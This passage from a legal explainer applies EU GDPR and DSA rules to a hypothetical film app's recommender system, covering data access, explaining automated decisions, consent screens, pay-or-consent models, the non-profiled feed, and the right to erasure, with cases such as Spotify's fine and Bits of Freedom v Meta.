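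- Her inferred interests with their scores, including the wrong ones, which she can then correct.
- The purposes for which the company uses each kind of data.
- The sources of anything she did not supply herself, such as a data broker or the company's own software.
- The recipients by name. The CJEU held in January 2023 (C-154/21) that a general category such as "service providers" is enough only if the company cannot yet identify them, or if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.
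- The retention period for each kind of data, or the event that ends it.
- The countries outside the EU to which her data went and the safeguards for the transfer, as well as her rights and where to complain.

This answer resembles the notice, but it has to be specific to Marta. If she has never used the shop, it should not leave her wondering whether a parcel company has her address.

A company of any size has to automate most of this work. Spotify told IMY that it answered 753,575 access requests between May 2018 and June 2019, when it had 232 million monthly users. At the same rate, the film app would receive about 16 requests a day. Spotify divided its answers into layers. Users could download their playlists, payment details and the past year's streaming history within about a week, technical log files took two to four weeks, and customer service dealt with anything else. IMY did not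 list this layering among the breaches in Spotify's general procedures. It seems reasonable, as long as people who receive the first file know that they can request more data.

### Whether the company must hand over the embedding

There is a strong case for giving Marta her embedding, even if it consists of 128 numbers that nobody can interpret. It is personal data, and Article 15 gives her the right to a copy of the personal data a company processes about her, with no exception for data that are hard to read. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU indicated that a customer could use the right of access to obtain a credit profile that a company had computed about her. An embedding is also a computed profile, but it is much harder to read, and the Court has not yet ruled on embeddings.

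Article 12 requires intelligible answers, so the company should explain the list of numbers rather than withhold it. In a May 2023 case about the Austrian credit agency CRIF (C-487/21), the CJEU required a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, and treated context as essential where a company has generated them from other data. Disclosing one user's list, without the films' lists, would also reveal almost nothing that the company could claim as a trade secret. A competitor with thousands of users' embeddings and their viewing histories could perhaps learn something about the model.

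The best answer is probably a file with the numbers and a page of explanation. The numbers alone go out of date quickly because the company retrains its model from random values every week. The same tastes can produce a quite different list of numbers the following Monday, and Marta would learn nothing from comparing the two. The explanation could show which films score highest and lowest for her, and which parts of her history led to those scores.

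In the earlier two-number example, Marta's list is (0.9, 0.1), a heist film at (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.75 and a romance at (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.27. The company recalculates her list without her crime rentals, keeping every film's list fixed. If her new list is (0.4, 0.5), the heist film scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.47 and the romance scores 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.53. The company can then tell Marta that the heist film ranks above the romance because of her crime rentals. It does not have to retrain the model to find this out, because only her list changes.

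### Explaining the logic of an automated decision

Where Article 22 applies, as it may to rankings of job applicants, the company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", both in the notice and in response to an access request. Companies and regulators disagreed for years about what this meant. The CJEU gave its main answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

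A mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed to contradict the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not given her a proper explanation, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert, who proposed that the agency disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after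 hers, so that she could check the result.

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation however complex its system is. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how much different data about her would have changed the result.

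In the earlier example of the recruiter who reads only the first 20 of 400 applications, the software might rank one applicant 143rd. Sending her the source code would not help. An adequate explanation might be that the software compared her experience, qualifications and location with the advertisement, that her two years of experience lowered her position most, and that with five years she would have come about 15th. She could then point out that the software missed three years at an earlier employer.

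The words "actually applied" matter for recommender systems because many services add captions such as "Because you watched *Solaris*". If separate software writes the captions after the model has ranked the films, a caption may name a film that had little effect on the ranking. This is a minor irritation when the service recommends films, but a jobs site that explained an Article 22 decision this way would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of giving an explanation that does not match the decision.

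The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. The company can no longer refuse just by citing a trade secret. The Court did not say whether a company must send the material unprompted every time it withholds something, or only once the person complains. The conflict should arise less often than companies fear, because the law requires an explanation that an ordinary person can follow, and such an explanation rarely gives away an algorithm.

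### What the company owes when Article 22 does not apply

The GDPR does not seem to require companies to explain the logic behind an ordinary list of film suggestions. It requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, and Article 22 will hardly ever cover such a list. One could argue that "at least" leaves room for a wider duty, but there would be little point in mentioning those cases if companies always owed the explanation.

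The company must still give Marta information about how it uses her data. The EDPB draft cites recital 60 of the GDPR, under which people should be told that profiling exists and what its consequences are, even when Article 22 does not apply. The draft also quotes earlier guidance that calls explaining the logic good practice in such cases and requires enough information to make the processing fair. Marta also keeps her right to a copy of her data, including the inferred interests and, probably, the embedding. If the company is a platform, Article 27 of the DSA also requires it to explain in general terms how its ranking works.

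If the company offered only its own films and stock, Article 27 would not apply either. Marta could find out that the company had profiled her and see the labels, but she would have no clear right to know why *Stalker* was at the top of her screen on Tuesday. This limit is probably acceptable because so little depends on the answer, although a company that can easily calculate it has few good reasons to refuse.

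### The 2019 complaints against streaming services

The group noyb tested these rights on streaming services within a year of the GDPR taking effect. On 18 January 2019 it filed complaints against Amazon Prime, Apple Music, DAZN, Flimmit, Netflix, SoundCloud, Spotify and YouTube. In *Netflix, Spotify & YouTube* (2019), noyb reported violations at all eight. Fortune (2019) reported that SoundCloud and DAZN had ignored the requests, while YouTube and Flimmit had at least sent data that people could understand. Netflix answered in 27 to 30 days, according to a results table in Payments Industry Intelligence's *GDPR gets real*, but noyb considered its answer incomplete as well.

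Spotify has its headquarters in Sweden, so noyb's complaint, filed in Austria, went to the Swedish authority, IMY. IMY opened an investigation in June 2019 and later added complaints from the Netherlands and Denmark. It decided the case on 12 June 2023, more than four years after noyb complained. According to PPC Land's *Stockholm court upholds Spotify's €5.4 million fine for data transparency failures*, noyb had to take IMY to court to get a decision.

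IMY fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5.4 million. Besides the vague categories and retention periods, it objected that users could not tell whether their data had left the EU, which countries they had gone to or what safeguards applied. It also found that Spotify explained its technical log files only in English by default. Spotify replied that the explanations changed so often that it would have to send them to translators several times a month, and that only two people had asked for a translation, out of about 340,000 requests for log files. The low number of translation requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who cannot follow an explanation often give up without asking for a better one.

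The individual complaints involved more basic failures. One person received their data late, and partly in a form they could not understand. Another did not receive all of their data, or any of the information about purposes, recipients and retention. IMY ordered Spotify to give the second person a full answer.

Spotify appealed, and on 3 June 2025 the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm upheld the whole fine, as Digital Policy Alert's *Sweden* also records. PPC Land reports that the court considered the breaches of low seriousness but thought Spotify's turnover and number of users justified the amount. Spotify could still ask the Supreme Administrative Court to hear the case, though that court normally takes only cases that set a precedent.

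The first decision in the Netflix case took even longer. In December 2024, almost six years after the complaint, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €4.75 million for failures between 2018 and 2020. Netflix's privacy statement did not explain clearly enough why and on what legal ground the company used personal data, which data it shared with others and why, how long it kept them, and how it protected them outside Europe. Netflix also gave too little information on these points to customers who asked for their data. It has since revised its privacy statement, and it objected to the fine.

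In its 2019 table, noyb put the maximum fine at €163 million for Spotify and €415 million for Netflix, so the actual fines were about 3% and 1% of those figures. The Swedish case also did not test the substance of Spotify's recommendations. IMY did not examine whether Spotify had a legal ground for its use of the data, and when it reviewed the general procedures, it did not check the copies users received against Spotify's internal records. A company could therefore meet every requirement in the main part of the decision and still leave an embedding out of its answers without anyone noticing.

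### Refusing abusive requests

Article 12(5) allows a company to refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The provision gives repetition as an example, which left companies unsure whether a first request could qualify. The CJEU decided in *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24) on 19 March 2026 that it can.

The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), describes a man living in Austria who signed up for the newsletter of a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany, and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused. When he claimed compensation, it argued that he was known for doing this and had made the request only to obtain damages. The Court held that a company may refuse a request whose sole purpose is to set up a later claim for compensation. Covington's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of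 Access* (2026) explains that a single request can be excessive because of its nature, not only because of how many came before it.

Under the ruling, a company that rejects an access request as abusive must prove the abuse to a high standard, according to Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That a First Data* (2026), which advises companies not to treat the judgment as an invitation to reject difficult requests. The Court also confirmed that wrongly refusing a request can itself give rise to damages. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR* notes that people who hand over their data to manufacture a claim cannot recover damages for the resulting loss of control, because their own conduct caused it.

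Planning to sue does not in itself make a request for data abusive. In October 2023 the CJEU had held (C-307/22) that a patient could obtain a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim over his treatment. The two judgments can be reconciled by looking at why the data exist. The patient had been treated and wanted to know what had happened, whereas the optician alleged that its subscriber had signed up only to create grounds for a claim. Marta, who has rented films for years, would be in the patient's position even if she asked for her log during a refund dispute.

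The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could move that line. It would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The company would have to show only reasonable grounds for believing that a request is excessive. Read literally, the rule on abuse might cover the dental patient, as well as journalists and researchers who use access requests to test services. Much would depend on how strictly courts interpret "abuses". The lower standard of proof would probably matter more from day to day, because few people will go to court over a company's reasonable but mistaken suspicion.

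The Commission also proposed relaxing the duty to give notice in simple customer relationships where people can be assumed to know the basics already. The exemption would cover only activities that are not data-intensive, so a service that records 300 events a month for each user would be very unlikely to qualify.

*CEF 2026* (2026) describes a joint review of how well organisations comply with Articles 12 to 14, which the EDPB launched on the day of the *Brillen Rottler* judgment. Data protection authorities from 25 countries and regions are taking part, some by opening enforcement cases and others by sending questions that may lead to enforcement later. They planned to compare their findings in the second half of 2026, and the joint report has not yet been published. The authority in the German state of Brandenburg chose to focus on recruitment agencies, so its findings may show how candidates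 learn that software has ranked them.

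## Asking for consent and honouring refusal

The film company has to tell Marta how it uses her data, and for some uses it also has to ask for her consent. It can probably rely on legitimate interests to rank films by her rentals. But it needs her consent under the tracker rule to measure how long she pauses over a poster, because the app has to take that reading from her phone. The company would also be wise to ask before it lets outside sellers advertise to her based on what she watches.

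The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what a person wants. Article 7 adds that the company must be able to prove it and must make it as easy to withdraw as to give. Suppose the app asks Marta three questions when she first opens it:

1. May we measure how long you look at each film, to choose films for you?
2. May we also use these measurements to train the model that orders films for all our customers?
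3. May we use what you watch and buy here to choose which outside sellers' advertisements you see?

Each question has Yes and No buttons of the same size and colour. A line underneath lists who receives the data, how long they keep it and where Marta can change her answer.

### Testing the screen against each condition

Consent is freely given only if Marta can refuse without being penalised. If she answers No three times, the app has to open and rent her films as before. Her suggestions may be slightly worse as a direct result of not using the measurements, but removing her watchlist would be a penalty, and so, arguably, would asking again at every launch until she gives in. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that a company's dominant position does not by itself invalidate consent, but is an important factor in deciding whether users had a real choice. Even on a small site, a jobseeker who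 suspects that refusing will hide her from employers is not choosing freely.

Consent also has to be specific, so the screen has separate questions about recommendations, training and advertising. The model has to be trained before it can recommend anything, but it can be trained without Marta's measurements, so she can answer Yes to recommendations and No to training. In August 2025 an Austrian court upheld a decision against the newspaper *Der Standard*, which had asked readers for one blanket consent to several purposes. Consent also doesn't extend to new purposes, so if the company later wants to use the measurements to set rental prices, it has to ask again.

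Marta's consent is informed only if she has the main facts before she answers. Under the EDPB draft, a company that processes data for advertising must explain the processing, including any profiling, before it collects consent. In *Planet49* (C-673/17), a 2019 case about a German lottery site, the CJEU held that people must also be told how long cookies last and whether other companies can read them. If the screen lists only "our partners", Marta won't know who receives her data. If the ranking vendor wants her measurements for its own product, the screen has to name the vendor and include a separate request for that use.

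*Planet49* is also the leading case on what counts as unambiguous consent. The site had ticked the cookie box in advance, and the Court ruled that leaving it ticked is not consent, because nobody can tell whether the person read the text beside it. The film app therefore has to treat closing the screen as a refusal. Special-category data require explicit consent, so an app that wanted to learn from orders for pharmacy-only medicines would need a separate question that mentions medicines.

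The company must be able to prove each Yes. In *Orange Romania* (C-61/19), a telephone company's contracts stated that customers had agreed to it keeping copies of their identity cards, but its sales staff may have ticked the box themselves. The CJEU held that the telephone company had to prove that customers had validly consented. The film company should store the account, the time, the answers and the version of the text that Marta saw. If she agreed in March and the company rewrote the question in June, the June version is not evidence of what she agreed to.

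If users can give consent with one tap on the first screen, a route through Settings, Privacy, Advertising, Partners and a confirmation box is too long for withdrawing it. Users must also be able to keep using the service after they withdraw consent. In December 2023 the CNIL fined Yahoo €10 million, partly because Yahoo told mail users that they would lose access to their mailboxes if they withdrew consent to trackers.

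If an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent to process personal data, Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent to give or authorise that consent when the child is under 16. Member states can lower the age to as little as 13.

### Screens that steer people towards Yes

A consent screen can contain all the required wording and still mislead people. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million, partly over the screens for creating a Google account. The screens steered people towards cookies for personalised advertising and away from those for generic advertising. Google also didn't clearly tell people that they had to accept one kind or the other to use its services. The CNIL held that their consent was invalid. Google had made it easier to refuse personalised advertising in October 2023, but it still did not give people enough information.

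Italy fined Meta €805 million over its "gallery suggestions" tool. According to Business AM's *Meta krijgt boete van 805 miljoen euro* (2026), Meta accessed the photo galleries of Android users without their explicit consent. Regulators found the tool misleading and ordered Meta to introduce a clear opt-in for every feature that opens users' media. Any recommendation service could easily make a similar mistake by asking users whether they want better suggestions without telling them what it will read to make them. The film app's first question therefore mentions the measurement before the benefit.

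The DSA also prohibits deceptive design, but Article 25(2) excludes practices that the GDPR covers. Under the EDPB draft, which law applies depends on whether the design involves personal data and whether the behaviour it influences relates to the use of those data. A consent screen with a brightly coloured Yes beside a faint grey No would fall under the GDPR, but a false countdown that hurries people into renting a film probably would not. In its response to the draft, Meta objected that such broad criteria could bring almost all modern digital design under the GDPR. This objection seems overstated, because the criteria only determine which law governs a design that is already deceptive. After the consultation, the EDPB revised one example to clarify that it refers to designs that manipulate people into providing personal data.

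### Paying to refuse

Some companies let people choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a version without it. Meta introduced this model on Facebook and Instagram in November 2023, charging €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones. Meta relied on a ruling from four months earlier, in which the CJEU accepted an "appropriate fee" for an equivalent alternative.

In Opinion 08/2024, adopted in April 2024, the EDPB concluded that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if users can only choose between consenting to behavioural advertising and paying a fee. It asked platforms to consider also offering a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data, such as advertisements matched to the page on screen. The opinion does not ban fees, but a fee must not be so high that people feel compelled to consent, and each company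 must assess this for its own service.

The companies mainly argue that the Court accepted a fee and did not mention a free third version. They also argue that a service costs money to run, that personalised advertisements earn more than generic ones, and that people who refuse both payment and profiling leave others to cover the cost. These arguments are reasonable, especially for a small newspaper whose readers can easily go elsewhere, but weaker for a social network, where leaving means losing contact with friends. Meta challenged the EDPB's opinion in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in April 2025 because the opinion had no binding effect on the company.

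The European Commission reached a similar result under another law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on the largest digital companies, called gatekeepers. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs users' consent to combine their personal data across its services, and must offer those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because, between March and November 2024, it had made users choose between consenting and paying, which did not meet this requirement. Meta replied that the Commission was forcing it to offer an inferior service and that the change amounted to a tariff worth billions.

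Meta had already cut its prices in November 2024, to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on phones, and added a free version with less personalised advertisements. In December 2025 the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would give EU users a new choice between sharing all their data and seeing fully personalised advertisements, or sharing less and seeing less personalised ones.

For gatekeepers, the dispute has now moved from whether a free alternative must exist to how much data it may use. The Commission and the EDPB also drafted joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR. Digital Watch's *Public consultation* reports that, under the draft, consent will rarely be freely given when users must choose between tracking and a fee. A gatekeeper also may not repeat a request for the same purpose within a year, even in slightly different words. Talus still called the guidelines a draft in May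 2026.

The film app is not a gatekeeper, and probably not one of the large platforms that the EDPB's opinion addresses, so it may be able to charge an appropriate fee, but it would have to show that the fee is necessary. Suppose the company earns 60 cents per user per month from advertisements based on users' profiles, and 35 cents from advertisements based on the film being watched. Marta's refusal then costs the company 25 cents a month. A fee of €5 a month would be twenty times that amount and would look like a penalty for refusing. The company could also show her advertisements based on the film instead, so it would struggle to argue that any fee is necessary.

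### What has to stop when Marta withdraws consent

Suppose Marta answers Yes to all three questions in March, then changes all her answers to No at 21:14 on a Tuesday in May. Her withdrawal applies from that moment, and everything the company had already done based on her consent stays lawful.

When a user withdraws her consent, her phone must stop measuring pauses at once. The company must also stop using the measurements it already holds to rank films for her, and keep them out of the next weekly training run. The advertising system can no longer choose advertisements based on what she watches and buys. In November 2025 the CNIL fined the French card business of American Express €1.5 million, partly because its website went on reading existing trackers after people had withdrawn their consent. Whether the company must also erase the old measurements depends on the rules on deletion.

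The company can keep the record of her rentals for its accounts, because it never relied on her consent for that. It can also keep ranking films by those rentals if it relies on legitimate interests and told her so at the start. Marta may not expect this after answering No three times, so the settings page should say that her rentals still affect her list and offer a way to stop that too. After she withdraws consent, the company should not switch to legitimate interests as its legal ground for the pause measurements, because the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent do not allow it.

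The model trained the previous weekend already reflects her pauses. The next weekly training run can leave them out if the software that assembles the training data checks the consent record each time. If a company instead copies last week's training file and adds the new events, her pauses will stay in the data indefinitely.

Marta is also logged in on a tablet, which has been offline since Monday and still stores her old Yes. If only the phone records her No, the tablet will keep measuring her pauses. The company should hold her answer on its servers, have each device check it on connecting, and discard any pause measured after 21:14 on Tuesday. Discarding this data later does not stop the tablet from collecting it while offline, so a stored Yes should also expire after a short time without a connection.

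Her refusal also has to reach the ranking vendor, which may hold a copy of her recent events so that it can respond quickly. The company can instruct the vendor to stop by sending it her account code, the purposes she refused and the time. The company's system should keep sending the message until the vendor confirms receipt. Otherwise, a single network fault could leave the vendor using her data for months.

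If the vendor also uses the data for its own purposes, Marta may not know which of the two companies to contact. The CJEU dealt with a similar problem in *Proximus* (C-129/21), an October 2022 case about Belgian telephone directories. A subscriber asked Proximus to leave his number out, but it published the number again after receiving new data from his telephone operator. The Court held that when several controllers rely on the same consent, a person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them, and that controller must tell the others.

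The company can test all this by withdrawing consent on an account of its own and then watching the network traffic, much as the CNIL's inspectors did with the FNAC app.

### Three ways to turn personalisation off

Withdrawing consent affects only uses that rely on consent. The GDPR provides another way to refuse uses that rely on legitimate interests, and the DSA provides a third way to refuse on the largest platforms.

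| Route | Where it applies | Whether the company can refuse | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent (Article 7 GDPR) | Uses that rely on consent, at companies of any size | No | Those uses, from that moment |
| Objecting (Article 21 GDPR) | Mainly uses that rely on legitimate interests, at companies of any size | Only for compelling reasons, and never for direct marketing | The uses the person objects to |
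| Choosing the non-profiled option (Article 38 DSA) | Recommender systems of very large platforms and search engines, whatever the legal ground | No | Ranking by profile and, in the EDPB's view, profiling for later recommendations |

An ordinary objection under Article 21 has to concern the person's own situation. Marta might explain that she watched a run of films about cancer while her father was ill and no longer wants to see them in her suggestions. The company must then stop using the data, unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests or it needs the data for legal claims. While it considers her objection, she can ask it to restrict its use of the data under Article 18. A company would probably struggle to show a compelling reason to rank films by profile for someone who doesn't want it, but it might have a better case for keeping her events in a system that detects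 stolen accounts.

Marta has an unconditional right to object to direct marketing and need not give a reason. Under the EDPB draft, direct marketing includes targeted advertising, which the draft describes as presenting a commercial message directly and individually to a person. A notification that reads "Rent *Stalker* tonight" plainly fits that description. A row of films chosen for Marta, each with a rental price, comes close. The company could reply that she opened the app to browse and that the films have to appear in some order. That may be right, but the company gains little by arguing the point with one customer out of 2 million.

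The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, finalised in November, warn companies not to choose this legal ground automatically because it seems less constraining than others. One of its constraints is people's right to object. Under the guidelines, measures that limit the effect on people also count when weighing their interests against the company's, so accepting every objection without argument could help the company justify its ranking.

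To get an entirely unpersonalised list from the film app, Marta would have to withdraw consent for the pause measurements and object to the use of her rentals. The company cannot expect her to know which legal ground covers which data. The simplest design is a single "Personalisation off" switch, which the company treats as both a withdrawal and an objection. The app could then show her bestsellers or new releases.

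Someone who picks the non-profiled feed on a very large platform may not realise that other profiling can continue. Article 38 covers only recommender systems, so any consent they gave to personalised advertising on another screen remains in force until they withdraw it.

### Whether profiling must stop while the option is on

Article 38 does not specify how very large platforms must present the non-profiled option, or what they may do with data they collect while someone is using it. In its 2025 draft, the EDPB filled these gaps using two GDPR principles, data minimisation and data protection by default.

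Under the draft, a platform should present the profiled and non-profiled options equally when someone first uses the service, without nudging them towards the profiled option. The platform may use the profiled option only after the person has chosen it. While the non-profiled option is on, the platform cannot lawfully collect data to profile the person for future recommendations, even to prepare for them switching back. Someone who switches several times a day should not be profiled during any non-profiled period.

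If Ben reads a profiled feed from nine to ten, a chronological one until noon and the profiled one again until one, the platform could learn his interests only from the first and third periods. It could still record his activity in the middle period for other purposes, such as security, if it has a legal ground. Training the recommendation model on data from those two hours would be risky, because the data would affect Ben's embedding, and so his profile.

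An EDPB (2025) factsheet states the rule more broadly, saying that the non-profiled option should not track people's behaviour or personal data. Taken literally, this would exclude a chronological feed of the accounts someone follows, because the list of those accounts is personal data. The legal test is narrower and allows such a feed, because sorting posts by time from a list that Ben made himself does not evaluate or predict anything about him.

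The board adopted the final guidelines on 17 September 2026. Their summary keeps equal presentation, the ban on nudging and the stop on profiling, and adds that platforms should honour users' choices. The EDPB consultation report explains other changes to the draft. The final text addresses whether a platform must keep using the non-profiled option until the person actively changes it, and clarifies that the stop covers profiling "for the purpose of recommendations", which leaves profiling for advertising to other rules.

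Under the draft, platforms could use records of people's choices only to comply with the DSA, and could not keep a history of earlier choices. This was a problem where the profiled feed relied on consent, because the company must be able to prove when someone agreed. The final version allows other uses of these records if the platform has a separate legal ground, which should make it easier to keep such proof. The new summary does not mention the draft's rule that people must choose the profiled option first, but the draft's summary didn't either, so the omission is weak evidence that the rule was dropped.

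Meta argued in its response to the draft that neither the DSA nor the GDPR contains these requirements. It pointed out that Article 38 requires an accessible option but does not require platforms to present it at a particular time or make people opt in to the profiled feed. It also argued that users switch between feeds freely and do not expect one to get worse because they used another, and that starting and stopping data collection within a session is technically difficult. In its view, equal presentation would turn a personalised social network into a generic information service and interfere with its freedom to conduct a business.

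In its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the draft's provisions on equal presentation, prior choice and the stop on profiling. But it objected that the board had repeated industry claims about the usefulness of recommender systems without mentioning that companies also use them to maximise screen time and sales. It wanted the board to examine whether large-scale personalisation without consent is compatible with fairness and data minimisation at all.

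The board derived these rules from the GDPR, which also applies, though Meta is right that they do not appear in the text of Article 38. The GDPR provides a good basis for the stop on profiling, because a platform needs a purpose for every use of personal data. "In case he changes his mind" is a poor reason to keep profiling Ben after he has asked for a feed without it. If he returns after a month, his suggestions will be a month out of date, a real drawback but one he can accept. Stopping profiling is also technically difficult for systems that update a profile after every tap, but a platform that records which feed was on can filter out events from the unprofiled feed before training.

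The requirement of prior choice is harder to defend. If a platform may use a profiled feed only after someone has chosen it, the platform can hardly ever rely on legitimate interests to show that feed from the start, and in effect needs something close to consent. The board can cite data protection by default in support of this requirement, but the GDPR does not rank consent above legitimate interests. EDRi's question about personalisation without consent concerns the same problem, and the board would have done better to answer it directly. The board's guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge may eventually have to decide.

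### Bits of Freedom v Meta

A Dutch court has ruled on the related questions of how easy the non-profiled option must be to find and whether it must stay on. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam in 2025, using a fast procedure because the Netherlands was due to hold elections that October. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the group's complaints that Facebook and Instagram made the non-profiled feed hard to find and returned users to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. The group also complained that users who did switch got a noticeably different interface without some essential functions.

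On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom, finding that the two services "do not sufficiently empower Dutch citizens" to choose freely, as AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025) reported. The court reasoned that users who deliberately choose the non-profiled feed do not deliberately reverse that choice by moving to another part of the app. Making people choose again each time causes choice fatigue, which the court considered contrary to both the DSA's ban on deceptive design and its rules on recommender systems.

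DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains that Meta had to make the option directly and easily accessible and keep it on when users moved around the app or reopened it. The court gave Meta two weeks, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should end with the elections, in which case the order would have expired before Meta complied.

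The Amsterdam Court of Appeal postponed Meta's deadline to 31 December 2025. Meta released the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users still had the old interface in mid-March. Fabbri reports that Meta attributed this to bugs and other technical problems. If a court treated the incomplete rollout as non-compliance, a penalty of €100,000 a day would have reached the original €5 million limit on 19 February.

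Meta also appealed against the ruling itself. According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta dropped all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing and contested only procedural points, such as whether the case was urgent. In March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because the old limit had been too weak an incentive. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not re-examine the facts.

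By August 2026 Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The group had tested the apps repeatedly for months, and found it hard to tell a bug from an experiment or a failure to comply, because Meta often shows different users different versions of the same screen. Bits of Freedom and Meta are still discussing whether the company made all the changes on time.

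The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. The courts also did not decide whether Meta may keep profiling people while the non-profiled feed is on, so they did not settle Meta's dispute with the EDPB. Bits of Freedom, EDRi and other groups have a wider complaint pending with the Irish authority that supervises platforms under the DSA. Meta maintains that the matter belongs to the European Commission and EU-level regulators, but by July 2026 the Commission had not published guidance on how the switch between feeds should work. In August 2025 the Commission invited tenders for research that included how often people use such a switch.

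## Deleting a user's records

When Marta withdrew her consent, the company had to stop using her pause measurements, but those it had already collected may still be on its servers. Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, lets her have her personal data deleted in certain cases. Suppose that on 3 June she emails customer service: "Please delete everything you have about me." She doesn't have to mention Article 17 or fill in a form. The company has to work out which of her data the right covers, find and delete every copy, and answer her by 3 July.

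### When the company must delete and when it can refuse

Asking is not enough by itself, because at least one of six grounds has to apply. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which reports on a joint investigation by 32 authorities, lists them. In the film app they would work like this:

1. The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. Once Marta has left, it can't need her viewing history to choose her next film.
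2. She has withdrawn her consent, and no other legal ground covers the use. This applies to the pause measurements.
3. She has successfully objected to the use, or has objected to direct marketing. This applies to the rentals that the company uses for ranking under legitimate interests.
4. The company has used the data unlawfully, for instance because its app read them from her phone without the consent it needed.
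5. EU or national law requires the company to delete the data.
6. The company relied on consent to collect the data for an online service when she was a child.

While Marta's account is open, the company can argue that it still needs her rental records to rank films for her. But it is hard not to read a request to delete everything as an objection too, so the company would need compelling reasons to keep using them. For training, it would have to show that it can't do without the records of one customer out of 2 million. In practice, nearly everything the recommender system holds about her falls under at least one ground for deletion.

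Some companies try to get around the second ground, withdrawal of consent. The EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026) reports that the Danish authority questioned six online casinos, and some answered that if a customer withdrew consent, they would find a new legal basis instead of deleting the data. The authority attributed this to confusion about what a legal basis is.

Even when a ground for deletion applies, a company can keep data that it needs for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics; and legal claims. Two of these regularly matter for a film app.

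Organisations can often refuse erasure requests because the law requires them to keep accounts. In the two years to August 2025, the Danish data protection authority closed 3,536 GDPR complaints, of which 532 concerned erasure. In most of those 532, it concluded that the organisation should not delete the data, citing national laws such as the Bookkeeping Act.

The second ground for keeping data is legal claims. If Marta is disputing the charge for a film that wouldn't play, the company can keep the payment and playback records for that film until the dispute ends. It can't keep her other events in case she later sues over something else. Among three Slovenian transport services, a bus operator and a bike-sharing company generally granted every deletion request once the customer had paid what they owed, while a car-sharing company usually refused because traffic penalties and accidents can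 lead to later claims. In this respect, a film app is much more like the bike-sharing company than the car-sharing company.

The exception for statistical purposes looks like a weak basis for refusing to delete records used to train a model. It applies only if deletion would make the work impossible or seriously impair it, and removing one user's records does neither. Recital 162 of the GDPR also excludes statistics used for decisions about particular people, and a recommendation model is used to choose what each person sees.

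Legitimate interests are not among the five exceptions to the duty to delete, and they matter only when a company responds to an objection. Yet almost all the Bulgarian organisations that had received deletion requests and answered the authority's questions about them cited legitimate interests as grounds for refusing requests or continuing to use the data.

### From the request to the reply

If the company receives 100 deletion requests a day and each takes half an hour to process manually, the work takes 50 hours a day, which would require more than six full-time staff. The company therefore needs software to process the ordinary requests so that staff only handle the difficult ones.

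The company first records the date it received the request, because Article 12(3) sets the same time limits as for an access request. It has one month from receipt, or up to three if the request is complex or there are many. If it needs the extra time, it has to tell Marta why within the first month. A company that receives 100 requests every day can hardly use that number to justify an extension. Article 17 separately requires deletion "without undue delay", so a company that can delete her data in a week shouldn't wait for the deadline. None of the Danish casinos used the extension, and many of the Estonian companies surveyed finished within two weeks.

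The company next checks the requester's identity, because deletion is hard to undo and an angry former partner could use a false request to wipe out someone's account. If Marta writes from an unfamiliar address, the company can ask her to confirm the request in the app, where she is already logged in. Some Estonian companies demanded a digitally signed request in every case. The authority objected that the signature file contains the person's national identification number, so customers had to hand over more data to have data deleted.

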